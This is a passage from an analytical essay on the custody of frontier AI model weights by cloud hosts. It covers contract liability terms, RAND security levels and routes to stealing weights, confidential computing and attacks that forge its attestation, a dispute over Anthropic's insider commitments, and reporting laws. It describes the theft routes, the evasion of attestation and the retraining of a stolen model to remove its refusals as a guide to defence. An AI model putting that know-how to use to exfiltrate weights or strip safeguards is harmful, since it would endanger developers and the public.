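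SpaceX told the SEC that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Ninety days is ample time to copy weights to another host but may be too short to replace computing power worth $3.1 billion a month.

Anthropic must pay its largest hosts whether or not it uses their capacity. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), but the payments fall due only as the hosts deliver the capacity. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

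A developer with commitments on that scale cannot easily leave a host over poor security. It would need a contractual right to terminate. OpenAI has one if CoreWeave commits a material breach and does not cure it. A serious theft of weights would probably qualify, since CoreWeave could not make them secret again.

### Two limits on damages

CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI has one cap on liability for ordinary breaches and another for breaches of the security standards. CoreWeave redacted both amounts. Neither cap applies to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of confidentiality. Without the exception for gross negligence, New York courts would probably set aside a cap in such a case only if it were nominal, so OpenAI negotiated more protection than the courts would have given it.

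If outsiders stole OpenAI's weights because CoreWeave had failed to fix a known flaw, the two companies would probably dispute which provision applied. OpenAI would argue that the weights are confidential information. The confidentiality clause requires CoreWeave to protect such information from "disclosure to or access by any third party" at least as carefully as it protects its own most important secrets. On that reading, the theft would be a breach of confidentiality and CoreWeave's liability would be unlimited.

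CoreWeave would answer that the parties agreed to a specific cap on liability for security failures. That cap would have little purpose if every theft were also an uncapped breach of confidentiality, and New York courts prefer readings that give each clause some effect. On this view, the confidentiality clause applies only when CoreWeave itself reveals a secret. OpenAI could respond that the cap would still cover security failures that destroy data or interrupt service without exposing anything.

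CoreWeave's agreement with Meta states that a breach of the security section is not a breach of confidentiality, so CoreWeave's liability for a theft caused by poor security is capped. The amount is again redacted. CoreWeave did not include that statement in its later agreement with OpenAI, which helps OpenAI's argument, although a court might give little weight to a contract with a different customer. The published Meta clause has no exception for gross negligence either, but CoreWeave redacted a sentence beside the other exceptions that might contain one.

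The kinds of loss a developer can claim matter as much as the caps. If CoreWeave breaches the security standards through ordinary carelessness, OpenAI cannot recover its own lost revenue or indirect losses. Meta's agreement also rules out lost profits, goodwill and "cover" (the cost of buying a substitute). These may be nearly all of a developer's losses if its model is copied.

CoreWeave promises to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims over an incident, in proportion to CoreWeave's share of the blame. If someone harmed by a stolen model successfully sued OpenAI, CoreWeave might have to contribute. Its equivalent promise to Meta covers only claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property or contractual rights.

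### Standard terms and D'Onfro's survey

AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". Under this wording, the customer remains responsible for securing its own files. AWS does not warrant that content will be secure. It may access content when necessary to maintain or provide its services, which is broader than the exception OpenAI obtained from CoreWeave. The general terms do not require AWS to tell the customer about a security incident, though a statute may.

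Neither side is liable to the other for lost profits or for "the value of your content". Any other liability cannot exceed what the customer paid in the previous twelve months for the services that gave rise to it. Customers in the United States generally must arbitrate disputes, so a ruling on whether these limits are valid is unlikely to become public.

For customers in the European Union who contract with AWS's European company, the liability limits do not protect AWS from liability for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) lists this among changes posted in September 2025, along with references to limits that the law imposes everywhere. A French developer and an American one could therefore have different rights over files on the same machine.

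Broad liability exclusions have been common in cloud contracts for years. D'Onfro collected 58 cloud storage contracts by hand and found that most included general disclaimers of any liability for lost data. An earlier survey of 31 standard contracts, which 27 providers offered to customers in the EU and UK, found many clauses that could harm customers' interests, according to Brookings' *The terms they are a changin watching cloud contracts take shape*.

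D'Onfro adds that where storage is a bailment, a court may have to examine the facts before it enforces such a disclaimer. AWS could reply that it accepts some duty of care and limits only the remedy, but a customer that cannot recover the value of its files has almost no remedy for losing them. AWS's standard terms also don't let customers pay more for a higher liability cap, an option New York law requires warehouses to offer.

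The survey is less useful as a guide to OpenAI's position, since OpenAI negotiated unlimited liability for gross negligence.

The table compares the published terms with what the law would require of a bailee.

| Bailee's duty | CoreWeave to OpenAI | CoreWeave to Meta | AWS standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care | Same care as for its own data, at least industry standards, and an unpublished list | Industry practice, encryption and an unpublished list | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures to help the customer |
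| Not use the property for itself | No access unless the law requires it | No access except to provide the service or obey the law | No access except to run the service or obey the law |
| Explain a loss | Notice, cooperation and preserved records | Notice and information about the incident | No notice clause in the general terms |
| Return or destroy the property | Zero retention, with a paid transition period | Deletion on request after an undisclosed period | 30 days to retrieve files if all bills are paid |
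| Pay for carelessness | Up to an undisclosed cap | Up to an undisclosed cap | Up to twelve months' fees, excluding the content's value |
| Pay for gross negligence | No cap | No published exception to the cap | No cap for customers in the EU |

### What a stolen model would cost

To see the effect of these limits, suppose that a developer pays its host $600 million a year for computing and $25 a month to store one terabyte of weights. Thieves exploit a flaw in the host's software and copy the weights. The developer spends $1 billion training a better model to regain its lead and loses $400 million in profit before the new model is ready. It also spends $10 million investigating the theft, which brings its total loss to $1.41 billion.

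Suppose also that the security cap in both CoreWeave agreements is $900 million, or eighteen months of fees. Like the other figures, this is an assumption, because the real caps are secret.

| Terms and type of failure | Cap | Most the developer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| AWS standard terms, flaw in the computing service | $600 million | About $10 million |
| AWS standard terms, flaw in the storage service | $300 | $300 |
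| CoreWeave's terms with Meta, security failure | $900 million (assumed) | $10 million, or $900 million if the new model is not "cover" |
| CoreWeave's terms with OpenAI, security failure | $900 million (assumed) | $10 million, or $900 million if the new model is a direct loss |
| CoreWeave's terms with OpenAI, gross negligence or breach of confidentiality | None | $1.41 billion |

Under the AWS terms, the developer cannot claim lost profit or the value of its content, which includes the cost of replacing the model. That leaves only the cost of the investigation, which AWS might dispute as an indirect loss. The liability cap depends on the service at fault, so if the flaw was in the storage service, the cap would fall to a year's storage fees. Those fees would be very low for a terabyte of weights, however much the model cost to train.

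Under the CoreWeave terms, the result depends mainly on whether the developer can recover the $1 billion for the new model. The developer would call it the direct cost of restoring what the thieves took. The host would reply that the old model still works and that the developer chose to replace it. The host's argument is stronger if the developer was going to train a successor anyway, as frontier developers usually do. Even an award of the full $900 million would leave more than a third of the developer's loss uncovered.

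Raising a liability cap would not necessarily help. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon runs through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and averages roughly $11 billion a year. A cap of twelve months' fees at that rate could exceed the cost of replacing many models, but Anthropic would still recover little if it had accepted the standard exclusion for the value of its content. A developer spending that much should therefore negotiate which losses count before negotiating the cap, and could agree in advance on a sum that the host would owe for a stolen model.

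### What remains secret

Colocation contracts cover less, since the operator has no software on the developer's machines. In its *Master Services Agreement* with The Cloud Minders, effective December 2024, the operator H5 Data Centers calls the company providing the space the "Data Center Licensor", a label that helps an operator deny that it is a bailee. H5 signed on behalf of each company that acts as licensor at one of its data centres. A developer with a similar contract should check which company owes the duties at its site, and whether that company could pay for a serious failure.

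The public can read CoreWeave's contracts partly because of a rule that has little to do with security. US companies generally don't have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but one exception covers contracts on which the business substantially depends. CoreWeave earns much of its revenue from a few customers, which is probably why it files their contracts. Cape Fear Advisors reported that in June 2026 SpaceX told the SEC it did not need to file its Anthropic agreements, arguing that its business could not substantially depend on agreements with a 90-day exit. A host can therefore hold a competitor's weights without having to publish what it promised about them.

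Anthropic's stock-market filing came with 33 exhibits, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google and a lease for chips, but no cloud hosting contract. CoreWeave also agreed to host Anthropic's models in April 2026. Its chief executive called the agreement a "multibillion-dollar contract", but the companies declined to disclose the precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

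Even the published contracts omit some of the terms that matter most for custody. CoreWeave redacted the caps, the deadline for reporting an incident to OpenAI and the names of its approved subcontractors. It listed the security standards as exhibits without attaching them. In both agreements, the order forms for particular batches of servers take precedence over the main text, so OpenAI or Meta may have negotiated stricter security or accepted weaker terms in an unpublished order form.

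US rules let a company redact terms that it treats as confidential and considers not material. By redacting the caps on what it might owe for losing OpenAI's data, CoreWeave took the position that they were not material to investors. The redaction is only weak evidence that the caps are small compared with CoreWeave's business, because companies routinely redact commercial terms.

The value of the caps may also have changed. Meta's agreement dates from 2023, and by April 2026 its deals with CoreWeave had reached about $35 billion, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*. If the cap is a multiple of fees, it may have grown with those deals. If it is a fixed sum that the companies have not renegotiated, Meta could be leaving far more valuable models with CoreWeave under the same cap.

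## Which attacks on the weights can only the host stop?

The general industry standards in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI do not specify which thieves a host must be able to stop. Developers and policymakers usually discuss that question using the SL1 to SL5 scale that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted attackers into five groups by skill, time and money. Each group has a matching security level, which a company reaches if it could probably stop that group.

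| Level | Attack that the company could probably stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
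| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also suggested security measures for each level, but a host that adopts every SL3 measure has reached SL3 only if those measures would stop a criminal syndicate. A developer with SL4 security in its own offices has SL2 security overall if it keeps a second copy of the weights with an SL2 host, since a thief needs only one copy.

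No developer publishes its security level (SL). In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were well behind. The estimate was informal and based on conversations with the companies.

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028. She argued that developers cannot reach SL5 without the large cloud companies and the US government. SL5 may require cutting systems off from outside networks and radically simplifying them, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. She left open whether a developer could still serve customers at SL5. If it could not, an SL5 host might be able to protect a model in training but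 not one that customers are using.

SL4 was still a goal in July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommended security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic did not commit to meeting that recommendation alone. It planned to maintain or improve its existing protections, which are weaker.

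### Who can block each route

The table sorts the main routes to the weights by the company that can close them.

| Route to the weights | Who can block it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen password or dishonest employee at the developer | Developer | Give few people access, and require two of them to approve a bulk copy |
| Wrongly set permissions in the developer's cloud account | Developer | Check regularly who can read which files |
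| A flaw in the host's login, key or storage service | Host | Design the service securely and repair it quickly |
| Another customer on the same machine | Host, or the developer by renting whole machines | Keep customers strictly apart |
| Tampered firmware | Host, with the server's manufacturer | Check the firmware at every start and between customers |
| Physical access to drives, memory or chips | Host | Guard the machines, log every visit and destroy failed drives |
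| A dishonest technician or administrator at the host | Host, and partly the developer | Give staff no means of reading customers' data |
| An order from the host's own management | Partly the developer | Confidential computing |
| A slow copy sent out over the network | Both | Limit and watch outgoing traffic |

The developer must do most of the work of preventing theft through its own accounts, because a host cannot easily tell an engineer from a thief who has the engineer's password. Mistakes in setting up cloud accounts are also common, even among specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for errors and found an unnoticed setting in its cloud environment that let an attacker impersonate other users.

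In other cases the customer cannot stop the attack. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of Microsoft's signing keys to forge logins to the email accounts of senior US officials. Stronger passwords would not have protected the officials, because the forged logins did not require passwords. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. When the panel reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. In *I.C.C. Metals*, a warehouse that gave a similarly incomplete explanation for missing metal had to pay for it in full.

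The US government dissolved that board in early 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, which wants Congress to restore it with the power to demand evidence. The think tank also says that separately built cloud services can share a flaw because they rely on the same open-source software. Nobody systematically checks the other clouds when a researcher finds a flaw in one. A developer that uses many hosts for its model, as Anthropic does, may have the same weakness at several of them.

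Other customers' programs are a danger on shared machines. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a program in one virtual machine could read memory belonging to the host's software on some common processors. The attack read about 32 bytes a second, so copying a terabyte of weights would take roughly a thousand years. But an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes long, and a thief who had the key could decrypt a stored copy of the weights. The largest developers mostly avoid this risk by renting whole machines.

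Renting whole machines still leaves the host in control of the firmware, the low-level software that starts a server and controls its parts. In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM, altered the firmware of its management computer and returned it. When the firm rented the same server again, the alteration was still there. A malicious customer could have used the same method to leave a way into the next customer's server. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in MegaRAC, a widely used program for managing servers remotely, that let them take over a server without a password. Only the host can patch such a program, and the developer usually cannot see whether the host has done so.

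Limits on outgoing traffic work best when both the developer and the host apply them. Anthropic made such limits a priority in its 2025 security work. At ten megabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes about 28 hours, and at a tenth of that rate nearly twelve days, which gives staff time to notice. A thief who controls the developer's servers can switch off a limit that runs on them, but not one in the host's network equipment.

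### Taking the host's staff out of the trusted group

A developer that keeps its own encryption keys protects its stored weights but not a running model. Confidential computing protects the running model too, by releasing the key only after verifying evidence about the machine.

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own premises. It uploads the encrypted files to the host and keeps the key on a server that the host does not control.
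2. The developer starts a protected virtual machine on the host's hardware. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data.
3. While the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The AI chips produce similar signed statements about themselves. This process is called attestation.
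4. The developer's key server checks the signatures against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the developer approved. If the host has altered anything, the fingerprint does not match and the server refuses to release the key.
5. If everything matches, the server locks the weights' key so that only the protected machine can open it, and sends it through the host's network.
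6. The protected machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted connection. The chips refuse requests from the host's software to read their memory.

The host's technicians can still switch the machine off and see how much data goes in and out, but they cannot read the weights with their ordinary tools. The developer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its own software and its own key server. This arrangement also weakens any later claim that the host was a bailee.

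This reduces the need to trust the host's staff more than the need to trust the host itself. On Nvidia's chips, the signature comes from a third party. But Amazon designs the Trainium chips that it rents to Anthropic, and Google also designs its own chips, so on those machines the host itself vouches for the hardware. A dishonest technician at Amazon might be unable to access the weights, but Amazon's management could in principle order a change to the chip's design.

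### Weaknesses, cost and use

Chip manufacturers generally do not promise that confidential computing will withstand physical attacks on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000. They placed the device between a server's memory and processor, recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With a stolen signing key, they could forge the attestation in step 3, including for systems with Nvidia chips. A forged attestation would cause a developer's key server to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

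The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its main software. Few outsiders have either, but a host has both. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the host, the party it is meant to exclude. The host's staff would still have to open a server and attach equipment to it, which cameras and witnesses might catch.

An attacker can exploit some flaws without physical access to the machine. In early 2025 Google researchers disclosed that AMD processors accepted forged updates to their internal instructions, so an administrator of the machine could undermine its protections. AMD issued a fix, but a developer depends on its host to install it. The developer can make its key server refuse any machine without the latest fixes, but that would shut down its own service if the host is slow to install them. Confidential computing also doesn't help if the developer's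 own program has a flaw, because a thief who takes over that program is already inside the protected machine.

Confidential computing slows models only slightly in the published tests. Phala, which sells the technology, found in 2024 that it slowed language models on Nvidia's H100 chip by under 7% on average, and almost not at all for the largest model tested. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to the chip, which matters less for a large model because it spends relatively more time calculating. But Phala tested single chips. A frontier model runs across many chips that constantly exchange data, and encrypting those exchanges adds work. Engineers also lose many of their usual tools for finding faults, and the host can no longer see what its customer is running.

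Public documents don't make clear how many of the frontier developers' machines work this way. Apple, Google and Meta have announced cloud services that process users' private requests on protected hardware, but mainly to keep the operator from reading the requests. OpenAI called for similar protection for weights in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic published a design for it with the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Publishing the design did not show that Anthropic's hosts had adopted it, and a critic soon took it as evidence that they had not.

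### Are a host's employees insiders?

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI risk, accused Anthropic of breaking its own security commitments. Anthropic had made those commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), where it pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For its most capable models at the time, it promised to meet ASL-3, a standard from its own scale rather than RAND's, and so to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights.

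The policy's promise covered attackers including organised criminals, terrorists, employees and corporate espionage teams. It excluded both state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

Habryka argued that hosted weights are only as safe as the host makes them. Claude was available from many Amazon and Google data centres, so ordinary data centres presumably held copies. If a senior executive at a host ordered a theft, the host's own espionage team could get physical access to the machines, falsify the access logs, or send a copy of the model to a machine it controlled. Anthropic could not independently check the cameras or logs. Habryka believed that a competent team with such access could extract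 the weights, and cited Anthropic's own design for confidential computing as a sign that data centres did not yet prevent this. He concluded that Anthropic was breaking its promise to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams.

He did not think a theft was likely. He guessed there was an even chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. He objected that Anthropic was doing less than it had promised in its written policy, but he did not call its choice reckless.

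Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said it did not cover the threat Habryka described. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, and pointed to CISA's similar definition of an insider threat. He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. Given what models could do at the time, he worried mainly about terrorists working alone or in small groups.

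Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counted as an insider. Habryka had assumed that the word meant Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would count as sophisticated. He estimated that the exception would grow to two or three thousand people if the word covered everyone at the hosts who could reach the machines. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to the weights. He acknowledged that he had used "insider" to mean people with that access, although the policy referred more broadly to access to the systems that process the weights.

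Under that narrower meaning, an Amazon executive with no authorisation to see the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage would apply to that executive after all. Anthropic would be keeping its promise only if the hosts' technical controls could stop such a person. Karnofsky guessed that the controls would make theft quite difficult but said he was not personally confident.

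Another participant defended the controls by pointing to Nitro, the system beneath AWS's virtual machines. AWS designed Nitro so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. This is a good answer to the threat of a rogue technician, but a weaker one to Habryka's worry about an order from the management of the company that builds the system. He replied that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could still get the weights. The TEE.fail attack, published a few weeks earlier, makes this plausible.

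Anthropic's account of the exception supports Habryka's reading of "insider". In the policy's record of changes, Anthropic explained that it had excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025 because the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. That reasoning applies more easily to a small group of Anthropic's staff than to the employees of three of the world's largest companies, two of which sold competing models. However, the definition depended on access to systems that process the weights, and a host's technicians literally have that access.

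Separating the developer's interest from the public's resolves much of the disagreement. If Google stole Claude's weights to improve Gemini, Anthropic would suffer about the worst commercial loss it could, but a terrorist would be no closer to having an unguarded model. Anthropic can choose to run that risk with its own property. In its policy, Anthropic made a promise about catastrophic harm to the public, so Karnofsky's focus on terrorists makes sense. But Anthropic had put corporate espionage on the public list, so readers could reasonably think it had promised protection against that too.

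Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. In February 2026 Anthropic instead rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Karnofsky wrote, in explaining the change, that he now better understood how hard it was to protect weights from the strongest attackers.

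The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer lists the attackers that the company undertakes to resist. Its recommendations for the most capable models refer to "malicious employees and other insiders" and include controls on employees and contractors, including a company's chief executive. A host might count as a contractor, but the policy is unclear on this. A responsible scaling officer at Anthropic must also review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This gives the company an internal check on hosting deals that outsiders cannot see.

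Anthropic recommends that companies defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but says that companies inside such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet. If one bound Google and Amazon, which both host and develop models, a developer inside it could follow the recommendation without protecting its weights from either. Its protection against a competing host would then depend on its contract with that host.

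### When the attacker is a model

RAND estimated how many skilled people and how many months an attack would take, and AI models are now doing some of that work. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with weak defences. According to AISI, which built the test, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

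AISI then built a much harder test, called Zero Energy, to learn whether a model could find its own way through a company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The work took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

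Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, unlike models in the institute's earlier tests.

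AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes several features that made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A large host has staff watching for intruders around the clock and a far bigger network than the simulated one. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

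The results are a better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy, because the thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. If a host lost GPT-6.2 Astra, the thief could use it to attack another host.

Other evidence suggests that the best-protected systems are still hard targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. Its success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from its predecessor's 17%, but it solved none in the most difficult category. OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest category. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

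Most attackers are not yet using anything so advanced. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in these attacks since September, largely because attackers were combining free hacking software with cheap open models. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on all organisations to act.

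The main consequence for hosts is that RAND's security levels have become harder to reach, though their definitions haven't changed. RAND imagined an SL3 attacker as ten professionals with up to $1 million. If a criminal syndicate can buy the equivalent of months of expert work for a few hundred dollars, a host needs stronger software defences than it did in 2024 to claim the same level. Syndicates have moved closer to intelligence agencies in hacking, but they still lack much of what an agency has, such as spies inside the company, legal cover and the ability to intercept equipment in transit.

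A contract that only names a security level, or copies a list of measures from 2024, could go out of date within months. A better term would require the host to have the strongest available models, with their safeguards off, attack its login, key and management systems, and to fix the flaws they find by a set deadline. At the prices AISI reported, computing costs would not be a serious objection. A host that skipped these tests would be in much the same position as the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, whose tugs lacked working radios even though radios cost little. Getting access to the models might be harder, since a smaller host would need a developer's permission to use one without its safeguards, but a frontier developer could supply its own model for the tests.

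SL3 is too low a target for a host that serves the most capable models. If a model could help a thief break into other companies or build weapons, its theft would endanger people who never agreed to the risk. An intelligence agency is a foreseeable thief, so SL4 is the more defensible minimum, though Thiergart's estimate suggests that few companies were close to it in 2025. A host cannot reach SL4 through better software alone, because an intelligence agency can also recruit a technician.

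Confidential computing deserves a higher priority than its weaknesses suggest. An AI model attacking from another country cannot attach a device to a server's memory, so it cannot use the physical attacks that defeat the protection. If it took over the host's hypervisor, the memory holding the weights would still be encrypted. The host would then need its guards, cameras and staff checks mainly against thieves who can get inside the building.

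## What security and incident reporting does the law require of hosts?

A contract can require a host to tell the developer about a theft, but it gives the public and the state no right to be told. Whether they are told depends mostly on cybersecurity laws, which bind companies that run important computer systems, including many hosts, and AI laws, which bind companies that develop models.

If someone steals weights from a host, the AI laws may not apply to the host, and the cybersecurity laws may not treat the theft as serious because they deal mainly with interrupted services and leaked personal data. To test this, suppose that thieves copy a frontier model's weights from a cloud provider's storage. The developer's service keeps running, the thieves take no user data, and nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

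| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Hosts, among many others | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | In force through national laws |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | "Without undue delay"; five days for stolen weights under a voluntary code | In force, with fines possible since August 2 |
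| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Hosts, among others | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Still a bill in late October; main duties expected around 2028 |
| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | Probably the larger hosts and developers | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Enacted in 2022, but still without a final rule in September |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 1 |
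| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

### Europe's rules for hosts

NIS2 covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud providers and data-centre operators. A cloud provider from outside the EU that sells services there must appoint a representative in a member state. Because NIS2 is a directive, the duties come from national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

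A host must manage its security risks and report any "significant" incident to a national authority. The largest hosts face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) lists the incidents that count as significant for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses.

One item on the list is the theft of trade secrets, but it covers only those "of the relevant entity", meaning the host's own, so the theft of a developer's weights would not qualify. Another item, which applies to cloud providers, covers most such thefts. It makes an incident significant if a "suspectedly malicious action" compromises the confidentiality of stored data related to the provision of the service. It sets no minimum number of affected customers, so the theft of one developer's files is enough.

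The phrase "data related to the provision of" a host's service more naturally includes customers' data, because storing that data is the service that many cloud providers sell. On that reading, the host in the example must send an early warning within 24 hours. A host could argue that the phrase means only its own operating data, such as passwords and settings, and that the drafters dealt with stolen secrets elsewhere, but that reading is strained.

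If the host exposes the weights by accident, however, the leak is significant under the same article only when it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users, or more than a million of them. A leak affecting one developer would rarely meet that test. The host might still have to report it if it could cost the host more than €500,000, including compensation to customers. Accidental exposure of a frontier model could therefore go unreported if the host's contract limited the compensation it owed the developer.

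Data-centre operators that supply only the building must also report when someone compromises physical access to the site, even if that person takes nothing. This suits colocation better than a rule about data, because the operator may have no way of knowing what the drives contain.

In all these cases, the deadline runs from when the host becomes aware of the incident. Under the regulation, a host becomes aware when, after an initial assessment, it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. A host that sees an unusual flow of data leaving its network therefore has some time to investigate before the deadline starts running. According to the regulation's preamble, hosts should also be able to detect attacks from abnormal outbound traffic, such as a bulk copy of the weights.

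NIS2 is weaker on notice to the developer. A host must, where appropriate, tell customers about a significant incident that is likely to harm the provision of the service, but copying weights does not interrupt the service. A separate provision requires hosts to tell customers who may be affected by a significant threat what they can do about it. A developer could rely on that provision, but it is an indirect way to get a warning.

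EU data-protection law is clearer. A company that stores personal data for another company must tell it about a breach without undue delay. If the thieves had taken the developer's chat logs, the host would plainly have had to tell the developer. This duty covers weights only if they count as personal data. One can argue that they do, because models can memorise parts of their training text, but that would be an odd basis for a duty to report the theft of a dangerous model.

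The security measures in the regulation are general. The Commission based them on international standards such as ISO 27001, which also appear in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. The regulation lets a host omit some of the measures if it records its reasons, but it requires hosts to take account of the likely severity of incidents, "including their societal and economic impact". A regulator could use that phrase to demand more from a company that stores frontier models than from one that stores shop inventories.

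### Europe's rules for developers

The EU AI Act binds a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Amazon is the provider of its own models but not of Claude, even when it sells access to Claude through Bedrock. The Act therefore does not directly regulate how most hosts protect other companies' weights.

The EU AI Act affects hosts indirectly, through the duties it places on model developers. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) explains that developers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, must protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Article 55 extends the security duty to "the physical infrastructure of the model". A developer that rents its infrastructure is therefore responsible for the security of a building it does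 not control, and can improve that security only through its contract with the host.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to decide which attackers their security must be able to stop, to keep a register of the devices and places where they store weights, and to encrypt the weights and control physical access to them. A developer would struggle to keep an accurate register without its hosts' help.

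The Act's definition of a serious incident does not fit a theft well. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In the example, none of these has happened yet. The developer might argue that it has suffered serious harm to property, but this would reopen the dispute over whether weights are property.

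The code closes this gap for its signatories. It lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the developer five days after learning of a breach to make a first report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is useful to a developer that may sue its host. A developer that has not signed could still argue that no serious incident had occurred until someone used the stolen model.

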